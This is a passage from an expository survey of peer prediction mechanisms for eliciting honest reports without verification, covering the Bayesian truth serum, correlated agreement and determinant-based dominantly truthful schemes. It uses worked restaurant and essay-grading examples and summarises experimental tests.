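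Kong and Schoenebeck measure the difference between two predictions by the Hellinger divergence, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. Two honest visitors see different things 30% of the time, and the divergence between their predictions is then 0.162, so the average payment for honesty is 0.049. When everyone uses the same uninformative strategy, they all make the same prediction, so the payment is zero. An honest person's prediction depends on what she saw, and any strategy that blurs the signals brings the predictions closer together.

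Honest reporting scores strictly higher than any equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except those that only relabel the honest answers. This holds for any number of possible answers, provided that no two signals are interchangeable as evidence about others. Groups can still score higher than honest reporting if members use different strategies. For example, if there are as many people as possible answers, each person could always give a different answer and predict that the others will give the remaining ones. Their predictions would then differ far more than honest ones. But this requires close coordination, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

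The Bayesian truth serum has an uninformative equilibrium, but it is a weak one. If everyone makes the same prediction, a person can change her answer without affecting her payment.

### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays people according to what eventually happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays them according to what the last participant believes. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed small probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how much they improved on the forecast just before theirs, with the final forecast *r* standing in for the truth. Someone who moves the forecast from *q* to *q*′ earns

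*r* ln(*q*′ / *q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*′) / (1 − *q*)).

The last few people receive a flat fee because a forecaster close to the end could profit by misleading the final one. Two matching forecasts of 99% earn more than two matching forecasts of 60%, so she would want to exaggerate to push the final forecast towards an extreme. If enough other people contribute information in between, her influence on the final forecast is too small for exaggeration to be profitable. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then a strict equilibrium if people share a prior and their signals are independent conditional on the true outcome.

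Suppose restaurant visitors take turns forecasting whether the restaurant is the noisy kind, in a market that opens at 50%. If many visitors take part and all are honest, the final forecast is close to certain. The first visitor then earns 0.213 on average and the second earns 0.134. The second visitor's average equals the truth serum's average information score, because both measure how much the true kind of restaurant reveals about one visit beyond what another visit already revealed.

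If everyone always says 99%, everyone after the first person repeats the previous forecast and earns nothing. The first person is an exception to Srinivasan and colleagues' claim that uninformative equilibria pay zero, unless the common forecast equals the market's opening forecast. She earns 0.637 by moving the market from 50% to 99%, three times what she would earn by being honest.

Unlike in the truth serum, leaving this equilibrium also lowers a visitor's payoff. A visitor who saw 1 and honestly reports 78.4%, while everyone else keeps reporting 99%, loses 0.200. The next visitor earns 0.200 by moving the forecast back to 99%. The equilibrium is therefore strict, although almost everybody earns nothing in it. Relabelled equilibria also remain, in which everyone reports 20% when they mean 80%.

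### Tests with real respondents

In their 2012 study *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth-telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum to ask psychologists about their own misconduct. Respondents earned donations made on their behalf rather than money for themselves. According to Prelec, the researchers told respondents that a formula rewarded truthful answers and that they didn't need to understand it, and linked to the 2004 paper for anyone who wanted to check. Prelec calls this the "intimidation" method. It relies on respondents believing the researchers, so if more of them confess, the reason may be that they were told honesty would be rewarded, rather than the scoring itself.

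Nobody knows how many psychologists have engaged in each practice, so a survey like this can't show directly whether the answers were honest. Some researchers estimate the number of hidden cases by asking people to predict how many offenders would admit to a practice. In one study in *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, 31% of participants admitted to gift authorship, which means listing an author who didn't earn the credit. They guessed that 42% of those who did it would admit it, which implies a true rate of about 73% if the guess is accurate.

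Weaver and Prelec wanted to be able to detect false answers, so they asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. They told some participants that those with truth-serum scores in the top third would each win $25. In the control group, a random third won $25. Within each group, some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

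People with the truth-serum incentive claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group, but about as many of the real ones. This was true even when they earned money for each claim. They also spent longer on the questionnaire (7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds). In another version, participants received payments based on their scores without explanation, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. This suggests that people can learn from the payments themselves, not only from being told that honesty pays.

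The first experiment gave participants little opportunity to reach an uninformative equilibrium. To save computing time, Weaver and Prelec scored each session against answers from earlier sessions, so participants could not have changed the standard by all giving the same answer. Paying a prize to the top third also fixes the total payout, so even in a group scored only against itself, members would average $8.33 each whether or not they were honest, and could gain from collusion only by saving effort.

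Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and paid one cent for every head they reported. The control group reported 43% tails. A group that expected a 50-cent bonus for a truth-serum score in the top third reported 47%, closer to the 50% that honest reports would average.

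The truth serum's formula probably didn't cause this improvement. The theorem requires that different signals lead to different expectations about others, and this condition fails because one person's coin flips reveal nothing about anyone else's. If everyone were honest and predicted 50% heads, both answers would score zero, and the extra cent would still make lying worthwhile. Frank and colleagues argue that the condition held because workers who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others. But that correlation is with what workers reported, not what they flipped, and it may reflect how common they thought lying was.

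The workers also never saw their scores while answering, and knew only that an algorithm developed by MIT researchers would assess their truthfulness. In a second experiment, with dice, Frank and colleagues compared this kind of announcement with a version that also displayed the current score next to each option. Both versions reduced exaggeration compared with the control group, but displaying the scores did not reduce it significantly further. The announcement alone may therefore account for most of the effect, and the effect might weaken if people came to doubt the announcement.

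## Correlated agreement: comparing answers across several tasks

The Bayesian truth serum asks people for predictions as well as answers. If people do several similar tasks, the operator can drop the predictions and compare answers across tasks. Two visitors who both call a restaurant noisy may have heard the noise, or they may call every restaurant noisy. The operator can't tell which from one restaurant but can from several, because people who agree out of habit agree just as often when they are describing different restaurants.

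### Subtracting agreement that comes from habit

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this idea into a payment rule for tasks with two possible answers. The operator picks a *bonus task* that both people did and two *penalty tasks*, one for each person. Both people earn 1 if their reports on the bonus task match, and both lose 1 if the first person's report on her penalty task matches the second person's report on his. Nobody knows beforehand which tasks will be bonus or penalty tasks.

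In the restaurant example, two honest visitors match on a shared restaurant with probability 0.70. Their impressions of two different restaurants are independent, so they match on those with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Honest visitors therefore earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average. Two visitors who always say 1 match every time on both the shared restaurant and the different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If both toss coins, they match equally often in the two comparisons and also earn zero on average.

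### The Delta matrix

Shnayder and colleagues give a short way of calculating such payments for any number of answers. For each pair of signals *i* and *j*, let

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*) × P(*j*).

P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first person sees *i* and the second sees *j* on the same task, and P(*i*) × P(*j*) is the probability of that pair if their signals were independent. A positive entry means that the two signals occur together more often than chance would produce. The *Delta matrix* is the table of all these entries. For the restaurants, it is:

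| | Second person sees 1 | Second person sees 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person sees 1 | 0.0975 | −0.0975 |
| First person sees 2 | −0.0975 | 0.0975 |

The number 0.0975 appeared earlier as the variance between restaurants in the share of visitors who find the place noisy. If all restaurants were equally noisy, every entry would be zero and even honest visitors would earn nothing.

Now let *F*(*i*) be what the first person reports after seeing *i*, let *G*(*j*) be what the second reports after seeing *j*, and let *S* be the score for a pair of reports, which here is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On the bonus task, the signals are *i* and *j* with probability P(*i*, *j*), so the expected score is the sum over all pairs of

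P(*i*, *j*) × *S*(*F*(*i*), *G*(*j*)).

The penalty has the same form, except that the signals come from different tasks and so have probability P(*i*) × P(*j*). Subtracting the penalty from the bonus leaves the sum over all pairs of

Δ(*i*, *j*) × *S*(*F*(*i*), *G*(*j*)).

Suppose the first person always reports *r*. The score is then *S*(*r*, *G*(*j*)), which is the same for every *i*, so each column of the Delta matrix contributes this score times the column's total. The column for *j* adds up to P(*j*) − P(*j*) = 0, so the payment is zero, whatever the second person does and whatever scores the operator has chosen. The rows also add up to zero, so the same is true if the second person always gives the same report. Answering at random without regard to the signal also earns zero, because the payment is then an average of the payments for constant reports.

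The table gives the payment to each visitor for every combination of simple strategies.

| | Second is honest | Second swaps the answers | Second always gives one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is honest | 0.195 | −0.195 | 0 |
| First swaps the answers | −0.195 | 0.195 | 0 |
| First always gives one answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No combination of strategies pays more than 0.195, and only two pay that much: everyone reports honestly, or everyone swaps the answers. Shnayder and colleagues call such a mechanism *strongly truthful*, meaning that universal honesty pays strictly more than any other strategy profile, except that a shared relabelling of the answers may pay the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider the swap unnatural and risky, since it loses money against anyone who is honest.

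### Paying for effort

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's own model, each task has a true answer that the operator can't see. A worker who makes an effort finds it with a probability above one half, and one who doesn't is right half the time. If two honest workers have accuracies *p* and *q*, and a share *h* of the tasks has the true answer "yes", each worker's average payment per task works out as

2(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) × *h*(1 − *h*).

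The expected payment rises with a worker's own accuracy as long as the other worker does better than chance, so workers have a reason to try hard as well as to be honest. The incentive becomes very small when nearly all tasks have the same answer. Two workers who are right 80% of the time earn an average of 0.18 per task if half of the images they check are violent, but only 0.007 if 1% are. The operator would have to multiply the payments by about 25 to restore the incentive.

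The restaurant payments also need to be scaled up, because a careful look costs 0.20 and earns only 0.195. If they are multiplied by 1.5, an honest visitor nets about 0.09 for each restaurant that counts once as a bonus task, and a visitor who always says 1 still nets nothing. Under output agreement, by contrast, raising the payment enough to cover the cost of looking also raised what an empty answer earned.

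However, people have to be willing to lose money. With the unscaled payments, an honest visitor loses 1 on about 15% of bonus tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a constant so that nobody owes anything. With the larger payments, that constant is 1.50. Visitors who always say 1 then receive 1.50 for certain, while honest visitors net 1.59 on average but sometimes much less. The constant doesn't change incentives for someone who cares only about the average, as the theory assumes, but a cautious person might well prefer the certain 1.50.

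### Best paid, but not best against everyone

The table shows that honesty is not the best choice against every partner. Against a partner who swaps the answers, honesty loses 0.195 and swapping earns 0.195. Against a partner who always says 1, every strategy earns zero, so everyone always saying 1 is still an equilibrium, although a weak one. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) accordingly classes Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule as informed truthful, a guarantee about which profile pays most, and not as dominantly truthful, the stronger property that the next section covers.

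A weak equilibrium is easy to leave if some other people are honest. If a fraction *f* of the other visitors are honest and the rest always say 1, an honest visitor earns 0.195*f* on average and a visitor who always says 1 earns zero on average. Ignoring the cost of looking, honesty earns more for any *f* above zero, whereas under output agreement it earned more only if over 75% of people were honest.

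This changes a good deal when looking takes effort. With payments at one and a half times the original, looking is worthwhile only if more than 68% of the others are honest, while at ten times the original, about 10% is enough. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone has some chance of being paired with a trusted rater, such as a teaching assistant, then large enough payments remove the equilibria in which nobody makes an effort. The operator doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are. But with a 5% chance of being paired with one, the restaurant payments would have to be more than 20 times the original.

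### Graders who merge neighbouring grades

Dasgupta and Ghosh left questions with more than two answers as an open problem. The obvious extension is to keep paying for exact matches, and this can go wrong. Suppose two people grade essays from 1 to 4, with these probabilities for each pair of impressions:

| | Second sees 1 | Second sees 2 | Second sees 3 | Second sees 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sees 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
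| First sees 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| First sees 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| First sees 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Each grade has a probability of 0.25, so independent graders would produce each pair of grades with probability 0.0625. Honest graders give the same grade 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so they each earn 0.17. But each pair of neighbouring grades is also slightly more likely than chance, with a probability of 0.07. If both graders report 1 when they think the work deserves a 1 or a 2, and 4 when they think it deserves a 3 or a 4, they match 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They each earn 0.20, more than they would by being honest, but the instructor receives only two distinct grades instead of four.

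Honesty is still an equilibrium here, since a grader who merged grades while the others reported honestly would earn less. But graders are paid more in the equilibrium where they all merge grades. Their reports there are still informative, but the payment rewards them for discarding information.

Shnayder and colleagues identify when this can't happen. They call signals *categorical* if seeing one makes every other signal less likely for the other person. The Delta matrix then has positive entries on the diagonal, where both people see the same signal, and negative entries everywhere else. Honest reports match on exactly the positive entries. Any other pair of strategies, apart from a shared relabelling, misses a positive entry or includes a negative one, so exact matching is strongly truthful for categorical signals. If instead the matrix is symmetric and the entry for two different signals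 is positive, merging those signals raises the payment by twice that entry. In the example, the gain is 0.015 for each pair of neighbouring grades.

When a question has only two possible answers, signals are categorical whenever they are positively correlated. With more than two, whether they are categorical depends on the question. Signals about whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks are probably categorical, but this probably isn't true when people choose among a thousand labels that include both "ape" and "monkey", because if one person sees an ape, the chance that another sees a monkey goes up.

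To find out how common the problem is, Shnayder and colleagues used the 325,523 course grades from the simulations described earlier. The grades came from 17 online courses and covered 104 questions with more than 100 submissions each. One question asked how well a student had presented their ideas, with options running from "Not much of a style at all" to "Strong, flowing writing style". Questions had at most five options, and most commonly three. The signals were categorical for only about a third of the questions with three options, and for none of those with four or five. On average, neighbouring grades were positively correlated, as in the example above.

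Like the simulations, these estimates assume that the grades were honest, and a habit such as avoiding extreme grades would distort the estimates. Even so, paying for exact matches looks like a poor choice for grading essays.

### Counting related answers as matches

Shnayder and colleagues introduced the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism to fix this. It changes only the scores. Two reports count as a match and score 1 if the Delta matrix has a positive entry for the corresponding signals, and they score 0 otherwise. In the essay example, a 2 now matches a 1, a 2 or a 3. The operator has to know which signals are positively correlated, but not how strongly.

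Honest graders now earn 0.215, the sum of all the positive entries. Graders who merge the grades into 1 and 4 still earn 0.20, so they no longer gain by merging.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that the mechanism is *informed truthful* whenever different signals lead to different beliefs about the other person. This means participants earn at least as much when everyone is honest as under any other strategy profile, and strictly more than under any profile in which somebody uses an uninformative strategy.

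To prove the first part, take any two strategies *F* and *G*. Their expected payment is the sum over all pairs of signals of

Δ(*i*, *j*) × *S*(*F*(*i*), *G*(*j*)).

Every score is 0 or 1, so a positive entry adds at most its own value to the sum and a negative entry adds at most zero. The payment therefore can't exceed the sum of the positive entries. Honest people earn this sum, since their score is 1 wherever the entry is positive and 0 everywhere else. If people randomise, the average score for each pair of signals still lies between 0 and 1, so the same limit applies. Both people receive the same payment, so neither can earn more by deviating alone, and honesty is an equilibrium.

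For the second part, an uninformative strategy earns zero because each row and column of the matrix adds up to zero. If every entry were zero, one person's signal would give no information about the other's, which the condition on beliefs rules out. So some entry isn't zero, and since the entries add up to zero, at least one must be positive, which means honesty earns more than zero.

The proof uses only the signs of the entries, not their sizes, so the graders don't have to be equally skilled as long as the same signals are positively correlated for every pair of graders. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), which develops a variant for rewarding parties who jointly train a machine-learning model, likewise derives all its guarantees from the pattern of signs.

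### Profiles that tie with honesty

Informed truthfulness allows other strategies to earn as much as honesty, as long as they use the signal. Shnayder and colleagues find two situations in which this happens, assuming no entry of the Delta matrix is zero.

The mechanism cannot distinguish signals that are *clustered*, meaning that they are positively correlated with exactly the same signals of the other person. If "ape" and "monkey" are each positively correlated with only "ape" and "monkey", a labeller who writes "monkey" for every ape scores no worse for it, even if everyone else is honest. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is a strict equilibrium when there are no clusters, that is, when no two rows and no two columns of the sign pattern are identical.

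Shnayder and colleagues aren't troubled by this, because a labeller still has to look at the picture to earn anything and has no reason to lie after looking. Their reasoning holds if one glance is enough. But if telling an ape from a monkey takes a second, more careful look, the mechanism doesn't reward the extra effort, and the labels may be as shallow as those in the ESP game.

The other situation is *paired permutations*, in which two people use different relabellings whose effects cancel out. Suppose that people report whether the wind is from the north, east, south or west, and that every pair of directions is positively correlated except opposite ones. If one person swaps north with east and the other swaps south with west, opposite directions remain opposite and all other pairs still count as matches. Both people earn as much as they would by being honest. Arranging this would take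 careful planning and gain them nothing, so it is mostly a technical exception.

About half of the 104 course questions had no clustered signals. The mechanism is strongly truthful for those questions unless they have paired permutations. The essay example has neither clustered signals nor paired permutations, so the only other strategy that can score as well as honest reporting is for everyone to relabel their answers in the same way.

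No rule of this kind that relies only on signs can do better. Suppose "ape" and "monkey" are clustered. Exchanging their two rows of the Delta matrix would leave the signs unchanged, so the operator would have to use the same scores. By the earlier argument about relabellings, honesty then can't earn strictly more in both cases than swapping the two words while the partner stays honest. Knowing the exact correlations doesn't always help. Shnayder and colleagues construct a family of distributions with three signals for which no choice of scores is strongly truthful.

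### Estimating the correlations from the reports

An operator who doesn't know which signals go together can estimate this from the reports, but people might then distort their reports to get better scores. Shnayder and colleagues' version of the mechanism splits the tasks at random into two halves. It estimates a Delta matrix from each half and uses the signs of that matrix to score the other half, so no report affects the scoring rule applied to its own task.

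Participants could still try to influence the scores for the other half, but they can't gain by it once the estimates are accurate. The proof above holds for any table of zeros and ones, including one the participants have chosen themselves, so no combination of strategies and scores pays more than honest reports with the correct signs. Constant answers still earn nothing. If everyone always says 1, for example, the estimated matrix contains only zeros, so nothing counts as a match.

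With a limited number of tasks, some estimated signs will be wrong, so the guarantee is approximate. For *n* possible answers, Shnayder and colleagues show that a number of tasks of the order of

*n*³ × log(1/δ) / ε²

is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no profile earns more than ε above honesty and that uninformative strategies earn strictly less than honesty. Doubling the number of answers multiplies the required tasks by eight, and halving the permitted error ε multiplies them by four. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it describes how the requirement grows and can't tell an instructor how many essays to assign. Mistakes about weak correlations matter least, because an entry close to zero contributes little to anyone's payment. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) goes further and treats the choice of scores itself as a learning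 problem, with the aim of reaching strong truthfulness.

### Similar tasks, shuffled order and one strategy

All these results assume that the tasks are alike, so that before looking, people have no reason to expect different signals from different tasks. If the tasks differ, the penalty no longer measures agreement by chance. For example, people who know that one place is a nightclub and another a library can match by reporting "noisy" for the nightclub and "quiet" for the library without visiting either. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) partly relaxes the assumption by giving each task its own Delta matrix. It also allows for questions whose answers are related, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine.

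The order of the tasks also matters. Suppose two visitors rate the same four restaurants in the same order and both report 1, 2, 1, 2 without visiting any of them. Their reports always match on the bonus task, but match only a third of the time on two different restaurants from the remaining three. They earn 0.67 on average, more than three times what they would earn by reporting honestly. Showing each person the tasks in a separate random order fixes this, because the pattern then falls on different restaurants for each visitor and the average payment returns to zero.

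Shuffling also means that someone who treats some tasks differently from others, for instance by looking at only half of them, earns the same on average as if she used a suitable mixture of strategies on every task. Shnayder and colleagues therefore need to consider only one strategy per person. But their argument requires each report to depend only on the signal for that task, which may not hold when people see a whole batch. Frongillo (2026) points out in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* that a student may adjust her grades to avoid failing everyone, and shows that with such behavior informed truthfulness can fail in a different multi-task mechanism.

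Correlated agreement has a similar weakness, even when everybody else is honest. In *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) consider a version in which two people answer the same two tasks. The operator picks one task at random, compares the first person's report on it with the second person's report on the same task, and subtracts the comparison with the second person's report on the other task. Zhang and Schoenebeck found by computer search that honesty is sometimes not the best reply when there are three or more signals.

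Their formula gives the same result for the essay example. Suppose a grader thinks that one essay deserves a 1 and the other a 2. If her partner is honest, reporting these grades earns her 0.08 on average, but reporting 1 and 3 earns 0.22. The penalty should compare her report with the partner's grade for an essay she knows nothing about, but here she has read that essay. A 2 counts as a match for every grade except 4, so it often matches the partner's grade for the worse essay. Reporting 3 exaggerates the difference between the essays and avoids most of those matches.

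To prevent this, Zhang and Schoenebeck choose the comparison task only from tasks that the partner did and the person being paid didn't. Her impressions of other tasks then don't affect her payment, and honesty is again a best reply to honest partners, even among strategies that use the whole batch. To make honesty the best-paid profile among all such strategies, they need a different scoring rule, which they call matching agreement. It picks whichever of the partner's two reports is more likely to concern the same task as hers, and pays her 1 if that report does and −1 if it doesn't.

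### What happens to the drifting cut-off

The essay graders' impressions are also more detailed than the grades they can give. Under output agreement, this caused their cut-off between "low" and "high" to drift until they all gave the same grade. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Dasgupta and Ghosh's penalty reverses the drift.

At the official cut-off of 0.1, 52.8% of all reports are "low". A grader whose impression is exactly 0.1 thinks another grader of the same essay has a 51.6% chance of reporting "low". Under output agreement she should therefore report "low" too, since that chance is more than half. With the penalty she should report "high", because 51.6% is below the overall rate of 52.8%. If the other graders use a given cut-off, her best reply is a cut-off about 27% as large, so repeated adjustment brings the cut-off back to 0 unless all reports are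 the same at the start. The constant equilibria still exist, but they are unstable, because when almost everyone reports "low", matching another grader's rare "high" earns a large reward.

The drawback is that the instructor can't choose the cut-off the graders end up using. If she wants "high" to mean exceptional and sets the cut-off at 1, 24% of essays are rated "high" at first. If the graders then move their cut-off a tenth of the way towards the best reply each round, the share rises to 47% after 31 rounds and eventually settles at half.

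Correlated agreement can avoid this problem. The instructor asks graders to use a four-grade scale, counts neighbouring grades as matches, and converts the grades into "high" and "low" herself. In simulations with the same distribution of impressions, *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* finds that graders settle on cut-offs of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. If the instructor treats only the top grade as "high", she passes about 30% of essays. If she paid only for exact matches, graders with impressions this noisy would merge the four grades into two, divided at 0.

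## Making truth the best choice whatever others do

Correlated agreement pays a group most when everyone is honest, but each participant still has to guess what the others are doing. An honest visitor whose partner swaps the two answers loses 0.195 per restaurant on average. Participants don't have to guess under a *dominantly truthful* mechanism, because honesty pays at least as much as any other strategy whatever the others do, and strictly more than an uninformative strategy when the others' reports carry information.

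### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each person the *mutual information* between her reports and someone else's. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. Claude Shannon's standard version is the sum over all pairs of reports of

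P(*i*, *j*) × ln[P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) × P(*j*))].

In the restaurant example, two honest visitors would each earn 0.079. If one of them reported 1 after half of her quiet evenings, each would earn 0.028. If she always reported 1, both would earn nothing.

Suppose that Ann and Ben rate the same restaurants and a forecaster wants to predict Ben's reports. Shannon mutual information equals the expected improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score from knowing Ann's reports. A forecaster who knew what Ann saw could apply Ann's strategy to it, so Ann's reports can't be more useful than what she saw. This is the *data processing inequality*. It holds whether Ben is honest, careless or reversing his answers, so Ann can't do better than to report what she saw.

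Other measures have the same property. One is the sum of the absolute values of the Delta matrix's entries, which is 0.39 for the restaurants. Kong and Schoenebeck show that honest people earn half of this, 0.195, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If only one person swaps her answers, the measure stays the same, but the rule's payment turns negative because the rule keeps the signs of the entries.

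The operator sees only reports, not the probabilities in the formula. Kong and Schoenebeck admit to some "wishful thinking" here, and their mechanism for this setting assumes infinitely many tasks. With few tasks, chance patterns look like information. If two people rate two restaurants by tossing coins, the chance is one in four that each person gives one restaurant a 1 and the other a 2. Their reports then look perfectly related, and the formula pays 0.69. On average they would earn 0.17, more than twice what honest visitors should earn.

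No correction can remove this error completely, as Kong (2026) explains in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*. The probability of any set of reports on *d* independent tasks is a product of *d* entries from the table of probabilities, so the average of any payment based on those reports is a polynomial in the entries. Shannon's formula contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial.

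### The determinant mechanism

An earlier paper by the same author, *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, uses a measure that is a polynomial: the square of the table's determinant. With two answers, the determinant is

P(1, 1) × P(2, 2) − P(1, 2) × P(2, 1),

which is zero when the reports are independent. For the restaurants, it is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975.

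When each task has two possible answers, the mechanism needs at least four tasks that both people did. The operator divides these tasks into two batches, tabulates how often each pair of reports occurs in each batch, and calculates the determinant of each table. Each person receives the product of the two determinants.

Suppose each batch contains two restaurants. Its determinant is zero if either visitor gives the same report twice. If each gives one 1 and one 2, the determinant is 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. With honest visitors, the determinant is 1 with probability 2 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.24 and −1 with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.045. The average determinant is therefore 0.195, or 2 × 0.0975. Since the batches are independent, the average payment is 0.195² ≈ 0.038. If either visitor always says 1, both determinants are zero and nobody earns anything.

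Squaring the determinant of a single batch would not work, because it would turn every −1 into a 1. Two coin tossers would then earn 0.25 on average, almost as much as the 0.285 honest visitors would earn.

The guarantee comes from the product rule for determinants. Let *U* be the table of probabilities for what Ann and Ben see. Write Ann's strategy as a table *S*, with a column for each signal that lists the probability of each report, and write Ben's as a table *T*, with a row for each signal. The table of probabilities for their reports is the matrix product *SUT*. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the average payment is proportional to

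det(*S*)² × det(*U*)² × det(*T*)².

Ann controls only the first factor. With two answers, det(*S*) is the probability that she reports 1 after seeing 1, minus the probability that she reports 1 after seeing 2.

| Ann's strategy | det(*S*) | det(*S*)² | Payment if Ben is honest | Payment if Ben always says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 1 | 1 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Swap the answers | −1 | 1 | 0.038 | 0 |
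| Report 1 after half of quiet evenings | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Always report 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With more than two answers, the determinant of a strategy still lies between −1 and 1. The proof is by induction on the size of the table. Expanding the determinant along one column gives a weighted sum of smaller determinants, where the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. If none of the smaller determinants exceeds 1 in absolute value, the whole determinant can't either. Only honesty and relabellings have a determinant of 1 or −1.

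So honesty earns Ann at least as much as any other strategy, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. No pair of strategies earns them more than both being honest, so the mechanism is also informed truthful.

### What dominance does and doesn't add

If Ben always says 1, every strategy earns Ann zero, so honesty is one of her best replies, but so is always saying 1. The uninformative equilibrium therefore exists here too, as Waggoner and Chen's theorem implies, although it is weak and pays nothing.

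If looking takes effort, Ann strictly prefers not to look when nobody else does. Four careful looks take effort equivalent to a payment of 0.80, so even with an honest partner, looking is worthwhile only if the operator multiplies the payments by more than 21. At 30 times the original payments, honest visitors net 0.34 each for the four restaurants. But if more than 30% of the other visitors always say 1, Ann does better to say 1 without looking. Kong and Schoenebeck think no mechanism without verification can reasonably be expected to make someone work when nobody else does.

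Dominance protects honest reporting against pessimistic beliefs. Under output agreement, a visitor who had a quiet evening should say "noisy" if she thinks more than 25% of the others always say it. With the determinant-based payment, once she has looked, no belief about the others' strategies makes a lie pay more on average. Participants don't need to share a prior, and the operator doesn't need to know one, or even know whether people tend to agree. If two friends have opposite tastes, both determinants tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive.

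The drawback is that a person who swaps her answers loses nothing, even if everyone else is honest. She would lose money under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so honesty is a strict equilibrium there but only a weak one here. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, by Zheng, Yu and Chen, traces the difference to what the operator knows. Suppose the operator sees the table of probabilities for Ann's and Ben's reports without the labels on Ann's rows. Honesty can be a strict equilibrium under every distribution the operator considers possible only if the operator could work out the missing labels. An operator who knows nothing about the distribution can't do this, but one who knows that visitors tend to agree can, because Ben says 1 more often in the row where Ann says 1.

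### Small and noisy payments

With four restaurants, honest visitors each earn 1 about 6% of the time, lose 1 about 2% of the time, and otherwise receive nothing. The standard deviation of the payment is 0.28, more than seven times the average.

Some of this noise comes from the arbitrary division into batches. Aznag and colleagues remove that part by averaging over all possible divisions, and prove that this gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of tasks. On the scale used here, each visitor earns 2/3 if both report two 1s and two 2s and their reports match on all four restaurants or on none. Each loses 1/3 if all four possible pairs of reports occur once. Otherwise, both earn nothing. The standard deviation falls to 0.21.

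Another approach is to make the noise irrelevant by rounding scores into a lottery with two outcomes, an idea that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) discusses and credits to Miller and colleagues. If there is only one prize, a participant can care only about the chance of winning it. But with four restaurants, honesty barely raises that chance. If a score of −1 meant no chance and a score of 1 meant certainty, honest visitors would win 51.9% of the time and those who always say 1 would win 50%.

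The problem becomes much worse with more possible answers. A batch's determinant is zero unless every answer occurs in it, so *n* answers require at least 2*n* tasks, which means four for a yes-or-no question and ten for a five-star rating. In the earlier example with four grades, two honest graders who mark the minimum of eight essays have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of a nonzero payment. Gains are only slightly more likely than losses, so the average payment is about 0.00000002. To cover a cost of 0.20 per essay, the instructor would have to multiply the payments by about 70 million. Correlated agreement pays the same graders 0.215 without any scaling.

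Honest reports earn nothing when the determinant is zero. In an example from Kong, there are three equally common signals, here called "good", "okay" and "bad". After "okay", a person's beliefs about what the other saw are halfway between her beliefs after "good" and after "bad". This makes the determinant zero even though "good" and "bad" are both informative, whereas correlated agreement would pay 0.11.

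### Whether another rule could do better

These weaknesses are hard to avoid. Aznag and colleagues study rules under which independent reports earn zero on average and neither person can raise the payment by distorting her signals. They prove that with three or fewer tasks, the only such rules pay zero on average whatever people report. With two possible answers and four or five tasks, the determinant rule is the only one, up to scale. Other rules become possible at six tasks, and *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) develops a wider family.

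Kong extends the result to more answers. When both people choose from the same *n* answers, any rule of this kind needs at least 2*n* tasks, and its average payment has the squared determinant as a factor. So every such rule pays nothing on average in the "good, okay, bad" example. If Ann rates restaurants from one to five stars and Ben only says yes or no, Ann's average payment must be zero under every distribution.

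These results assume a fixed number of tasks, and Aznag and colleagues avoid some of the limits by letting the number vary. To determine Ann's payment, the operator keeps giving both people new restaurants until she repeats her first report. She earns 1 if Ben gave the first and last restaurants the same report, and loses 1 if he gave the first and second the same report. With two answers, this takes three restaurants on average and pays honest visitors 0.077. It also rewards honesty in the "good, okay, bad" example. A faster version needs at most three tasks on average for any number of answers, but its payment can grow with the number of tasks. Once Ann has given the same report twice, she may be able to prolong the process and increase her payment by never giving that report again.

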